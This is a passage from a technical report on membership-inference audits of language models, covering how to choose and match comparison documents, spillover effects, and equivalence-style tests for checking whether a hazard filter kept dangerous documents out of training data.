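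Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training, as the Pile's creators did. A random split gives the training documents and the held-out documents the same mix of dates, topics and formats, apart from chance differences. Few developers publish such a split.

### OLMo-Detect

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) goes much further in matching documents after the fact. (Tao Shi, the lead author, is not the Shi of the Min-K% paper.) The benchmark uses the OLMo 2 models, whose training data anyone can search, and covers nine kinds of text, including web pages, code, scientific papers, mathematics and post-training conversations. Each kind has about 217,000 tokens of members and as many of non-members.

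For each kind of text, the team first collected non-members, which were documents from the same source that the Allen Institute had not used, either because the source's creators had held them out or because the institute had taken only part of the source. In three cases the institute had kept only documents above a quality threshold. For Stack Exchange, it required at least three votes for a question and five for an answer. In those cases, a random sample of the leftover documents would have been worse on average than the training data.

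*Boundary sampling* reduces this difference. The team took non-members from just below the quality threshold and members from just above it. The institute had kept web pages that scored at least 0.01811 on an automatic quality classifier. The benchmark's non-members scored 0.01809 on average and its members 0.01811. However, the benchmark then measures how well tests work on borderline documents, which may differ from typical members.

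Most of a document's wording can appear in the training data even when the document itself does not. The team therefore searched the whole training collection for every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each candidate non-member, and kept only candidates with fewer than 20% of their runs in the collection. An older benchmark had allowed up to 80%. In the documents that passed, an average of 5.3% of the runs appeared in the training data. The filter left no usable non-members from the institute's arXiv collection, so the team had to drop that collection, and the benchmark's scientific papers come from another source.

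The team then chose members to match these non-members. A search algorithm repeatedly swapped documents in and out of the member set to make its word frequencies as close as possible to those of the non-members. The two sets also had to contain the same number of documents and almost the same number of tokens. Where the documents had dates, the algorithm also matched the average date and the spread of dates. For scientific papers, the average dates were one day apart, on 14 and 15 December 2022.

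Finally, the team ran the blind check that Das and colleagues had recommended. A classifier that saw only which words a text contained had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text. This is reassuring, but one simple classifier finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none, and LAION-MI had passed a similar check on average. Jiang, Liu and Koyejo make this criticism of earlier benchmarks in general in the abstract of *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks*, and propose formal statistical tests to find differences that informal checks miss.

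Shi and colleagues ran 18 membership tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest scores, tied for the best AUC, 0.68, with a much more elaborate test that learned from labelled examples. The 15 tests that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.58.

The type of text affected the results more than the choice of test did. The eight most effective tests had an average AUC of 0.88 on a set of school mathematics problems, 0.90 on worked solutions to such problems, 0.62 on web pages and 0.50 on scientific papers. An auditor checking for hazardous papers should expect an AUC closer to 0.50 than to the headline 0.68.

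Even 0.68 may be too high. Banaei and colleagues point out that OLMo-Detect matches quality, date and vocabulary but not how hard each text is for the model. When they matched difficulty as well, no score that used only the tested model had an AUC above 0.566. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because the OLMo-Detect models are mostly larger and their training data contained some OLMo-Detect members several times.

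### What happened without matching

The team also built a second version of OLMo-Detect to measure how much the matching mattered. They kept the non-members but replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones that matched only in number of documents and tokens. They did this for seven of the nine kinds of text, since random choice made little difference to the vocabulary of the other two. The model had trained on the members in both versions, so a reliable test should have performed about equally well on each.

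Every test's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of text, and the largest change was an increase of 0.42.

Dropping the matching also moved AUCs in both directions. On a collection of mathematical web pages, it raised the AUC of perplexity, which ranks documents as the loss score does, by 0.29 and that of Min-K% by 0.23, but lowered that of the zlib ratio by 0.31. The zlib ratio had an AUC of about 0.57 on the matched version for the two smallest models, so without matching it probably fell to about 0.25. At that level, a member scores lower than a non-member about three times out of four. An auditor who used the zlib ratio with these comparison documents would have found that the suspect documents looked less like members than the known non-members did.

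The error caused by poorly matched comparison documents depends on both the test and the documents. Poor matching doesn't always exaggerate membership, so it doesn't make a negative result more convincing.

### When the model has trained on related text

Two groups of documents matched on vocabulary, dates and quality are still not comparable if the training data contained more text related to one of them. Training on one document changes the probabilities of similar documents, an effect that Banaei and colleagues call *spillover*. The table gives the size of this effect as the average gain over the twin for documents that their coin flips kept out of training.

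| Documents that were never inserted | Average rise in log-probability per token (nats) |
|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.0421 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.0107 |
| StackExchange posts | 0.0066 |

ArXiv papers that were never inserted into the training data rose by almost twice the 0.0232 that a single insertion adds, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. An inserted paper therefore rose by about 0.065 in total, only about a third of which came from the paper itself. Random differences between training runs cannot explain the rise in papers that were never inserted, since two models trained on the same data in different orders differed by only 0.0001 on average on never-inserted documents.

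The arXiv papers probably rose the most because most of the inserted text came from arXiv. But the smaller groups did not follow this pattern, so the researchers do not claim that spillover grows in proportion to the amount of related text.

Spillover can make a statistical threshold badly wrong. If the standardized ratios of non-members followed a standard normal distribution, their average would be 0 and only 1% would exceed 2.33. In the experiment, their average was 3.2 and 48% exceeded 2.33.

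Unmatched comparison documents can also hide members. When all document types shared one set of non-members, the high-scoring arXiv papers determined how high every other document had to score. This helps explain why the plain reference ratio identified no members in the false discovery screening, even when half the pool were members. When each type had its own non-members, the same scores from the same model identified 617 members, 593 of them StackExchange posts. An auditor who used the shared set and assumed that unidentified documents were excluded from training would have been wrong about all 593 posts.

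### Harry Potter and Leo Osborne

Spillover also undermines comparisons that seem ideal, such as comparing a published book with the author's rejected drafts, as dataset inference does. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a book changes what other people write, which they illustrate with Harry Potter.

Suppose a test compares the probabilities a model assigns to "Harry Potter" and to "Leo Osborne", an unused alternative whose first name and surname are just as common in Britain. A model that never trained on the books would assign a higher probability to the published name only because of what other people wrote about them. A fair comparison would need a model trained on an imaginary web in which every mention of Harry Potter had become Leo Osborne, and everything else that the books' popularity had changed was altered to match.

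Other papers may cite a scientific paper, reviews may summarize its methods, and students may ask about it online. If a filter removes the paper but leaves some of that discussion, the paper may score higher than an equally technical comparison paper that nobody has discussed, and a test could wrongly indicate that the filter missed it. The opposite mistake is possible if the comparison papers are discussed more.

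### Near neighbours of members

The false positive rate can be much higher for documents that resemble members than for non-members in general. The syndicated news articles described earlier are an extreme case because they are near copies, but in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Rezaei and Liu found the same problem with different images of similar objects.

In one hypothetical court case, an auditor accuses a company of training on private images. The company responds with images that it certainly did not use but that its model represents in nearly the same way as the disputed ones. If the membership test flags those too, the judge has reason to doubt the auditor's claim.

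The researchers tried this with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using similar images from another public collection. For one classifier, LiRA's false positive rate was 0.034% on the auditor's own non-members and about 32 times as high on the similar images. Another test, like the reference ratio, compares the classifier with models trained without the image. It flagged similar images about 1,800 times as often as the auditor's non-members. These classifiers were heavily overfit, with 97% accuracy on their training images and 58% on new ones, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

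Rezaei and Liu compare the problem to forensic tests of whether a particular gun fired a bullet. In studies where the gun that fired the bullet was always among the examiners' choices, the false positive rate was 0.02%. In a study without that guarantee, it was 1.5%. An auditor who measures false positives on unrelated text has a similar problem, because that text leaves out the non-members that the test is most likely to confuse with members.

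### Why more documents do not help

Increasing the sample size reduces random error, but a mismatch between the suspects and the comparison documents is a *bias*, which stays the same however many documents the auditor tests. Let $d$ and $f$ be the standardized effect and the leaked share from the sample-size formula, and let $b$ be the average difference between suspects and comparison documents that has nothing to do with training on the suspects, in the same units as $d$. Instead of $f d\sqrt{n}$, the test statistic for $n$ pairs is then centred on

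$$(f d + b)\sqrt{n}$$

If nothing leaked and $b$ is positive, the statistic is centred on $b\sqrt{n}$, so with enough documents the test will almost always report a leak. If $b$ is negative and larger in size than $f d$, the statistic tends to fall as the sample grows, so adding documents makes the test less likely to detect a real leak.

Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange documents, none of which were in the training data. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. With 13 properly matched pairs, it detects real training about 80% of the time.

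The same measurements show how a test could wrongly indicate that documents were excluded from training. In calculations made for this report from those results, inserted StackExchange posts rose by about 0.032 nats per token in total, including spillover, while arXiv papers rose by 0.042 without being inserted. An auditor who compared StackExchange posts with arXiv non-members would find that the posts scored lower on average, even though the model had trained on all of them. Testing a thousand posts instead of thirteen would only make that result look more certain.

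A small leak is especially easy to hide. When the leaked share is 2%, $f d$ is 0.02 × 0.71, or about 0.014, and an auditor with the exact twin needs about 31,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the leak. If nothing leaked but $b$ is +0.014, the same number of pairs gives an 80% chance of a false alarm. If 2% did leak and $b$ is −0.014, $b$ cancels $f d$, and the chance of detecting the leak stays at 5% for any number of pairs.

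Random assignment kept $b$ at zero on average in the KTH experiment, but an outside auditor cannot randomize which documents were included after the fact. To detect a 2% leak of arXiv papers, the auditor would have to match the two groups' average scores to within much less than 0.0005 nats per token, the shift such a leak produces. The KTH team had two groups of arXiv papers that they never inserted: the partners of the inserted papers and a separate background sample. The first group's average score rose by 0.0421 nats per token and the second's by 0.0440. That gap is about four times the shift from a 2% leak, though some of it may be chance, and the team had not paired the background papers by length and difficulty.

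## Choosing comparison documents for filtered hazardous material

Shi and colleagues could match members with similar non-members because the Allen Institute had kept some documents from each source and left out others much like them. A hazard filter leaves no such pairs, because it selects documents by subject. After a thorough biology filter, the training data still contains recipes, court rulings and undergraduate biology, but few or no papers on altering dangerous viruses. Matching the remaining documents to the removed ones by length, date and source doesn't eliminate this difference in subject, which is what concerns the auditor.

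The auditor also can't check the test in the usual way, by running it on similar documents that the model did train on. Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, trained a classifier to recognize members among whole books and papers, and reached an AUC of 0.856 on books and 0.678 on arXiv papers. Their method requires both members and non-members of the same type as the suspect document. They considered members easy to find, since most models train on sources such as Common Crawl, and non-members hard to find. With filtered material, members are the hard ones to find. If the filter worked, every document on the topic is a non-member, and the auditor has no members with which to measure how many the test would miss.

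The documents a filter misses probably differ from those on an auditor's list. Auditors tend to collect the best-known and most clearly hazardous papers, which a filter is most likely to catch. In an invented example, a filter targets 100,000 documents. It misses 0.1% of the 90,000 that use standard technical vocabulary and 20% of the 10,000 that don't, so 2,090 documents, about 2%, leak. If the auditor's 1,000 documents all use the standard vocabulary, only about one of them leaked. By the sample-size formula, with exact twins as the comparison documents, detecting a leaked share of 0.1% would take about 12 million pairs. If the list were drawn from the other 10,000 documents, it would take about 300 pairs.

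### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes a hazard filter in unusually complete detail. According to the study, none of the leading developers who mention filtering give precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, or how they judged the result.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of blocked terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data without further checks, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, that removes those scoring above a threshold. Running the classifier took less than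 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. It then trained them on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialist material, a stage it calls annealing. The models differ in how the team filtered the data for each stage.

| Model | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
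|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Strong filter | 8.42% (blocked terms only) | 9.36% (blocked terms only) |
| Weak filter | 8.42% (blocked terms only) | 4.96% (blocked terms, then classifier) |

In the annealing data, the classifier approved nearly half of the documents that the blocked terms had caught. The strong filter therefore probably removes a lot of harmless biology text, and the team says it chose to remove too much rather than too little.

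A page that describes a procedure in everyday words or in another language may contain one blocked term or none, and the filter would then keep it without the classifier scoring it. A test on the 24,453 documents used to build the list of terms would use the documents the filter was least likely to miss.

EleutherAI's team judged the filter by testing what the models knew. Always choosing the longest answer on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team used two harder versions. One drops the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and the other scores each possible answer separately so that the model cannot compare them. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no visible loss of general knowledge, and they resisted later training on up to 305 million tokens of related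 scientific text.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise measures performance, testing how well models predict the effects of mutations and which parts of a protein touch. Its findings on durability are less encouraging, because further training reversed the effects of filtering at relatively low cost.

These evaluations are directly relevant to the danger, but they do not show which documents the model trained on. A model might fail the questions even if hundreds of hazardous papers leaked into its training data, or answer some of them from ordinary textbooks even if none did. No membership audit of a hazardous-data filter appears to have been published on arXiv, where most research on membership tests is posted.

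### What a membership audit of these models could add

A membership test would tell EleutherAI little about its own filter, since it has released the data and anyone can search it. Auditing its models would instead show how well the tests work on hazardous material. The unfiltered model trained on hazardous documents and the strongly filtered one did not, so running a test on the same documents in both models would measure its true and false positive rates. Using the same documents would also avoid any mismatch between the training documents and the comparison documents.

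The filtered and unfiltered models differ more in their training data than the models in the KTH experiment. The KTH team changed only about 0.2% of one training stage, whereas the strong filter removed more than 8% of the documents and nearly everything on one subject. The unfiltered model would assign a higher probability to a hazardous paper partly because it trained on that paper and partly because it trained on thousands of related ones. In the KTH data, the effect of related documents was larger than the effect of the document itself. An auditor could measure the effect of related papers here by testing both models on hazardous papers that appeared after EleutherAI's data was collected. If the unfiltered model's probabilities are higher for those papers by nearly as much, the test is mostly detecting the subject.

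The result would still have some use. A developer usually wants to show that it removed a subject, not a particular file, and a general rise across the subject would count against that claim. But such a test would resemble an exam on what the model knows, and an exam is easier to interpret.

The two filtered models allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same pretraining filter and differ only in the annealing stage. In that stage, the weakly filtered model trained on documents that contained blocked terms but that the classifier approved. These documents are biology texts near the border of the hazardous category, and they are members for only that model. They are probably closer to what a filter lets through than any list of notorious papers.

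### Where non-members can come from

With most other models the auditor has to find comparison documents elsewhere, and each source has a different weakness.

| Non-members | Match with the suspect documents | Certainty that the model did not train on them | Who can get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from after the cutoff date | Poor, because topics and vocabulary change | High if the stated cutoff is accurate | Anyone |
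| Unpublished texts | Uneven, because drafts differ from finished papers | High | Their authors |
| Documents the filter only just removed | Good for borderline documents | Depends on the developer's claim | The developer |
| A random holdout | The best available | High, apart from near copies | A developer that planned ahead |
| Synthetic continuations | Good for short passages | High, unless the generator repeats memorized text | Anyone with the suspect texts |
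| Training data from after a checkpoint | Excellent, but not for the filtered topic | High for the model at that checkpoint | Users of fully open models |
| Random strings in the documents | Exact, but only for the string | Nearly complete | Anyone, if the documents contain such strings |

Texts from after the cutoff date are the easiest to collect, but they have the date problems that misled the early benchmarks. They are also too new for the training data to contain any discussion of them. The data may still contain discussion of an older paper that the filter removed, and this spillover can make the paper look like a member.

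**Unpublished texts** can differ too much from the suspect documents for a fair comparison, even when one author wrote both. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Bihe Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450. They then used dataset inference to compare two groups of posts the model had not trained on. The test wrongly identified one group as training data in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or lower. The versions used different numbers of passages from each post, and the groups generally became easier to tell apart as that number rose. Each post has its own subject, so further passages mostly repeat the same accidental differences. Unpublished hazardous texts are also scarce, and their owners have good reasons not to share them.

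Boundary sampling relies on the resemblance between documents a filter only just removed and those it only just kept. But an auditor who treats the first group as non-members assumes the claim under test, that the filter removed them. The auditor can instead test that claim by comparing documents just above the removal threshold with documents just below it, which the developer kept. If the filter ran, membership scores should be lower just above the threshold. If they aren't, either the filter did not run or the test is too weak. Because one group would be fully included and the other fully excluded, the comparison needs few documents, from about 13 pairs with an ideal reference model to a few hundred with the best score that doesn't use one. It can show that the developer applied the filter, but it does not cover hazardous documents the filter missed, which lie further below the threshold.

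A random holdout gives the developer comparison documents that match the filtered ones. Before filtering, the developer could randomly set aside half of the documents on a hazard list, then send the other half through the filter with everything else. If the filter catches them all, the model trains on neither half, and the two halves should get similar membership scores, apart from chance. Random selection prevents systematic differences between the halves, but with 500 documents in each, the test still couldn't reliably detect that 2% of the filtered half had leaked into training.

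The developer should remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it into training and holdout halves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that if a developer removes duplicates only from the training half, the two halves no longer have the same mix of documents. On some collections prepared in a similar way, earlier researchers found that a classifier using only word counts could separate the halves with an AUC of up to 0.86.

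Even an official holdout may not be clean. Shi and colleagues had to drop the arXiv papers and a group of mathematical source files from OLMo-Detect for the same reason, and both came from the test and validation portions of an existing collection.

Zhao and colleagues propose using synthetic continuations as the comparison documents. They cut the suspect texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tuned a language model on some of them. The model then wrote a new ending for each remaining passage from the same opening. The original ending is the suspect and the new one is the non-member. A classifier that saw only the text could barely tell them apart, with an AUC of 0.522. When GPT-4 paraphrased the texts instead, the AUC was 0.990, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

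To allow for the remaining difference, they trained two classifiers to separate original endings from synthetic ones, one using only the text and the other also using membership scores from the model under test. If the scores improve the separation, the model probably trained on the originals. In tests on 16 subsets of the Pile, the p-value was 0.04 or lower whenever the model had trained on the subset, and between 0.06 and 1.00 when it had not. The paper describes all the p-values in the second group as above 0.1, but it lists four between 0.06 and 0.09.

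The results from poor generators matter more to an auditor checking an exclusion. The researchers tried five inferior ways of producing the synthetic text, and each gave a p-value of 1.0 both for texts the model had trained on and for texts it had not. The synthetic style was so easy to recognize that the membership scores added no information. An auditor who read a high p-value as a sign of exclusion would have cleared every developer that had trained on the texts. The method also requires training a model to write more text like the suspect documents, which is a bad idea if they are dangerous protocols.

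CheckMIABench takes its comparison documents from training data that a model has not yet been trained on. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the documents used before and after any checkpoint are random samples of the same collection. Wang and colleagues took Pythia models saved shortly before the end of their first pass through the data, and treated earlier documents as members and later ones as non-members. To check the split, they ran four kinds of blind classifier, which do not use the model, and got AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. None of six published membership tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on this split, for any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

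The method requires public data, saved checkpoints and the exact order of training. Even with all three, it has a gap for filtered models. If a developer removed the hazardous documents before training, none appear before or after the checkpoint, so the auditor gets matched documents on every subject except the one under audit.

### Random strings

A comparison has an exact false positive rate only if somebody drew the target at random. The lemma of Zhang and colleagues then applies, as it does to canaries, so if the model did not train on the target, the target's chance of ranking in the top $k$ is at most $k$ divided by the number of candidates. A scientific paper does not meet this condition, because nobody chose it at random from a list of papers that its authors might have written. Zhang and colleagues also suggest watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in an author's choice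 of words, but authors have to add these before publication, as with canaries.

Some documents happen to contain random strings. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, point to cryptographic hashes (fixed-length codes computed from a file), shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. The rules for producing these strings are public, so an auditor can generate as many alternatives as needed and check whether the model ranks the real string unusually high. Rossi and colleagues report that they could identify, without false positives, which collections Pythia and OLMo models had trained on.

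Suppose the auditor finds four such strings in the 1,000 hazardous documents and ranks each against 99 new ones. If the model did not train on the four strings, each has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. If they were also generated independently, the chance that two or more rank that high is at most about 1.4%, so two such rankings would be good evidence of a leak.

Four may be about as many as the auditor can expect. Rossi and colleagues found 293 such strings in the Pile's validation and test data, about 0.2% of that 800-gigabyte collection. That is roughly one for every 5 megabytes, or every 270 papers of 5,000 tokens. The strings are also concentrated in code and technical forums. Biology papers contain many database accession numbers, but databases generally issue them in sequence rather than at random.

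If a hash identifies a popular file, a high ranking could also come from another page that quotes the hash. This would break the lemma's condition that nothing else in the training data depends on the string. As with canaries, four low rankings would not show that the filter removed the documents.

### Correcting for a mismatch

An auditor can try to adjust the scores of poorly matched non-members instead of finding better ones. In *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) start with known members and non-members of a different kind. They convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and learn from the non-members how the membership score varies with content. They then predict the scores of non-members with content like the members', and compare the members' actual scores with this prediction.

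The prediction is unreliable where the two groups hardly overlap. To estimate the error, the researchers sort the non-members by how much they resemble the members, learn to predict scores from the least similar, and compare their predictions for the most similar with the known scores. They repeat this over different distances, use the results to estimate the error at the actual distance between members and non-members, and subtract that error from the result.

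The reported results are lower bounds on $\mu$, which measures how much a model reveals about membership. At $\mu = 1$, members and non-members are at most as easy to distinguish as two bell curves one standard deviation apart. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on arXiv papers from February 2023, the bound was 1.49 with properly matched non-members. With papers from February 2026 as non-members, two versions of the correction gave 1.37 and 1.39. On an image classifier whose non-members were heavily brightened pictures, the uncorrected bound was 1.51 when it should have been 0.76, and the correction reduced it to 0.42. That underestimate is a cautious error for a privacy audit, which should not exaggerate leakage. But an auditor checking an exclusion needs an upper bound on what the model reveals, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with a large leak.

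Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee under assumptions that anyone could realistically check. The main assumption is that two non-members with the same content representation have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they come from. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) instead uses a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a document with given features belongs to one group rather than the other. This method needs the two groups to overlap, and Yang and colleagues found that its corrections often pushed the bound close to zero when the mismatch was large. A content filter creates an extreme mismatch. If it works perfectly, a hazardous document has no chance of being a member, so there are no members on the topic for either method to use.

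Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025) studied auditors who cannot hold the harmful material at all, such as imagery of child sexual abuse, which almost no one may legally possess. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, they simulated this by giving the auditor no examples of one class of images and then testing images from that class. LiRA, which relies on shadow models, found 1.4% of members on average at a 1% false positive rate, barely better than the 1% expected from guessing. The shadow models had never trained on the class, so they gave it almost no probability, and any confidence the tested model had in that class looked like a sign of membership.

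If an auditor uses a filtered language model as the reference for an unfiltered one, the reference could assign a low probability to every paper on the filtered subject. The test would then flag papers as training data even when neither model had trained on them.

Thaker and colleagues did better with *quantile regression*, which uses no shadow models. The regression is trained on non-members from other classes to predict, for each new item, the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. The method found 3.8% of members in the missing class. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it also found about 3.8% when between 100 and 900 of the 1,000 classes were missing, compared with 9.0% for an attack that had all the data. They proved that the false positive rate carries over to a missing class if that class is equivalent, for the regression's purposes, to a reweighted mixture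 of the classes used in training. This condition may be plausible for virology papers if the auditor has plenty of immunology and bacteriology, but it is less plausible for a laboratory protocol in an unusual format. The proof does not cover the true positive rate, which stayed low.

### Designing a test for the 1,000 documents

An auditor with 1,000 hazardous documents and a model whose developer kept no holdout could combine these methods. The figures below are original calculations, and those about leaks are based on the KTH measurements.

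The list of documents to test should include some that a filter might miss, such as pages with few technical terms, translations, and scans with spelling errors. The auditor should test these separately from the well-known papers, because pooling them would make any leak harder to detect.

The auditor then needs to match each document with a non-member of similar length and difficulty from the same kind of source. Texts from after the cutoff date are usually the only choice. To match difficulty, the auditor needs a model that trained on neither document. EleutherAI's strongly filtered model is a candidate, because the auditor can search its public training data. The auditor should use this model only for matching, since a filtered reference model would distort the membership scores.

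The next step is a *blind-classifier check*, which trains a classifier on half of the documents to tell the two kinds apart and tests it on the other half. An AUC well above 0.5 means that the matching failed, but an AUC near 0.5 doesn't rule out a mismatch. With 500 test documents of each kind, the standard error is about 0.018, so a true AUC of 0.52 would often go unnoticed. A mismatch in membership scores as large as the effect of a 2% leak corresponds to an AUC of only 0.506, which would take more than 20,000 test documents of each kind to detect.

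The auditor should therefore also run a *placebo test*, which repeats the procedure with a second group of non-members in place of the suspect documents. Since the model trained on neither group, any difference must come from the matching or from chance. Zhao and colleagues' blog experiment was a placebo test, and dataset inference failed it.

Several placebo groups are better than one, because the spread of their results shows how small a leak the audit could detect. The two groups of untouched arXiv papers in the KTH experiment differed by about 0.002 nats per token. If placebo results typically varied by that much, about 25% of the 1,000 documents would have to leak for an 80% chance of detection, even with the exact twin as the reference model. Without this variation between groups, 11% would be enough. Adding more documents would lower the required share only from 25% to about 22%, because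 it would not reduce the variation between groups.

With 19 placebo groups, the auditor could also rank the suspects' result among all 20 results. If the suspects were interchangeable with the placebo groups, they would rank first by chance one time in 20. This is the lemma applied to collections instead of strings. The auditor chose the suspects for their content, so they are not fully interchangeable, and the one-in-20 figure is only approximate.

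A placebo test shows whether the procedure raises false alarms, but checking whether it can detect training documents requires a *positive control*, a group of documents that the model did train on. The filtered subject has none, so the control has to come from a related harmless field that the filter would have left alone, such as plant diseases or general microbiology. The auditor can confirm membership by searching the training data if the model is open, but for a commercial model has to rely on sources that the developer almost certainly used, such as old Wikipedia pages.

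A control made only of members would be too easy to detect, because the suspects might include only a few members. The auditor should dilute it, for example by mixing 20 members with 980 non-members, and run the test on many such mixtures. If the test detects the leak in only 12% of them, as the KTH figures predict with the exact twin, then finding nothing among the suspects is very weak evidence that they were excluded. A control would also have exposed the badly made synthetic texts, which gave a p-value of 1.0 for both members and non-members.

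The control still differs from the hazardous documents in one way. The training data contains thousands of papers related to a harmless microbiology paper, but few related to a hazardous paper that the filter missed. The model would predict the hazardous paper less accurately, so training on it might leave a stronger trace, or the trace might fade faster without similar texts to reinforce it. EleutherAI's existing models can't be used to test this, because the unfiltered one trained on the whole subject. A test would require training a filtered model with a small random share of the hazardous papers put back, as the KTH team did with ordinary documents.

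## Tests that treat exclusion as the claim to be shown

Most of the tests described so far assume that the developer left the documents out, and the developer passes unless the scores contradict that assumption. A small or insensitive audit therefore favors the developer. Medical statisticians faced the same difficulty when companies wanted to show that a cheaper or more convenient drug works about as well as an established one. They swapped the hypotheses, so the study assumes that the new drug is worse by an important amount and the company must produce evidence against that.

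In a *non-inferiority trial*, researchers choose a *margin*, the largest loss of benefit they would accept, and the null hypothesis is that the new drug falls short of the old one by at least that much. *Fimasartan versus perindopril with and without diuretics*, the protocol for a trial in elderly patients with high blood pressure, sets the margin at 5 mm Hg. The new drug passes if the confidence interval for the difference, meaning the range of differences compatible with the data, lies entirely below 5. The researchers expected a standard deviation of 13 mm Hg. They wanted at most a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that falls short by the full margin and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good, so each group needs

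$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 13^2}{5^2} \approx 106.1$$

or 107 patients. A smaller trial has a wider confidence interval, which is more likely to extend past the margin, so a lack of evidence now counts against the company. An *equivalence trial* works the same way but sets a margin in both directions.

Researchers often claim equivalence without testing for it directly. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports that investigated or claimed equivalence. Of these, 59 based the claim on a non-significant test for a difference.

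### The smallest leaked share that matters

For a hazard filter, the equivalent of the margin is the smallest leaked share that matters, written here as $f_0$. The hypotheses become

$$H_0: f \ge f_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: f < f_0$$

Rejecting the null hypothesis supports the claim that the leaked share is below $f_0$, but not that it is exactly zero. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain that showing exact equivalence would take an infinite sample, which is why investigators use a margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* allows one exception, examining the entire population. For a language model, that would mean searching all the training data, which an outside auditor of a closed model can't do.

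The auditor has to name $f_0$ before seeing any results, or they could pick whichever value the data happen to rule out. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) likewise has drug companies specify the margin in advance. It distinguishes a larger margin, the whole effect of the old drug compared with a placebo, from a smaller one, the loss of effect that doctors would tolerate. Ruling out a loss as large as the first shows only that the new drug has some effect. Setting $f_0$ at 100% is like using that larger margin, and a pass means only that the developer did not train on the entire collection.

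Choosing a smaller $f_0$ takes a judgment about harm. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests asking what smallest difference would justify rejecting the new treatment. For a filter, that means asking how large a leak would give a model a dangerous ability. EleutherAI compared filtered and unfiltered models but did not measure what a 1% or 5% leak would teach a model. Limiting the share of leaked documents also treats all documents as interchangeable. An $f_0$ of 1% allows up to nine of 1,000 documents to have leaked, even if one of them is the most dangerous protocol on the list.

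*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) proposes that researchers without a principled margin use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. That is a reasonable convention in psychology, where sample sizes limit what anyone can learn, but in an audit, an auditor with fewer documents would tolerate a larger leak. With the exact twin from the KTH experiment as the reference model, the margin $f_0$ would be 11% for 1,000 matched pairs and 35% for 100.

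### How many documents a clearance takes

The earlier sample-size formula still applies, with $f_0$ in place of the actual leaked share. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, an article on trial design, notes that the two kinds of trial use identical formulas for continuous measurements when researchers use two-sided confidence intervals. But the 5% is now the chance of a false clearance when the leaked share is exactly $f_0$, and the 80% is now the chance that a perfect filter passes.

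If the auditor sets $f_0$ at 10% and has the exact twin, $d$ is about 0.71 and the test needs about 1,200 pairs. A 10% leak would raise the suspects' average score by 0.0022 nats per token over their matched non-members. The standard error of the average difference is 0.0009, so the auditor clears the developer if the observed difference is below about 0.0007. The table shows how often that would happen. The last column is for a developer who trained on LaTeX files and an auditor who scored PDFs, a mismatch that left only 35% of the effect in the KTH experiment. All the figures are original calculations that assume the variance stays the same.

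| True leaked share | Chance of clearance | Chance of clearance if the auditor scores PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 2% | 63% | 75% |
| 5% | 34% | 66% |
| 10% | 5% | 49% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 18% |

A developer whose filter leaked 2% passes 63% of the time. Passing is the correct result, because the auditor certifies only that the leaked share is below 10%. With 100 pairs, an ordinary test would miss a 10% leak 82% of the time. The reversed test would clear a developer with a 10% leak only 5% of the time, but it would also clear a perfect filter only 18% of the time. Certifying a share below 2% would take about 31,000 pairs.

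The auditor needs only the one-sided version, because a leak raises scores. But if suspect documents score far below their paired non-members, that is a sign of poor matching, and a two-sided equivalence test would not clear them. The two-sided test would need about 1,700 pairs instead of 1,200.

### Passing because the test is weak

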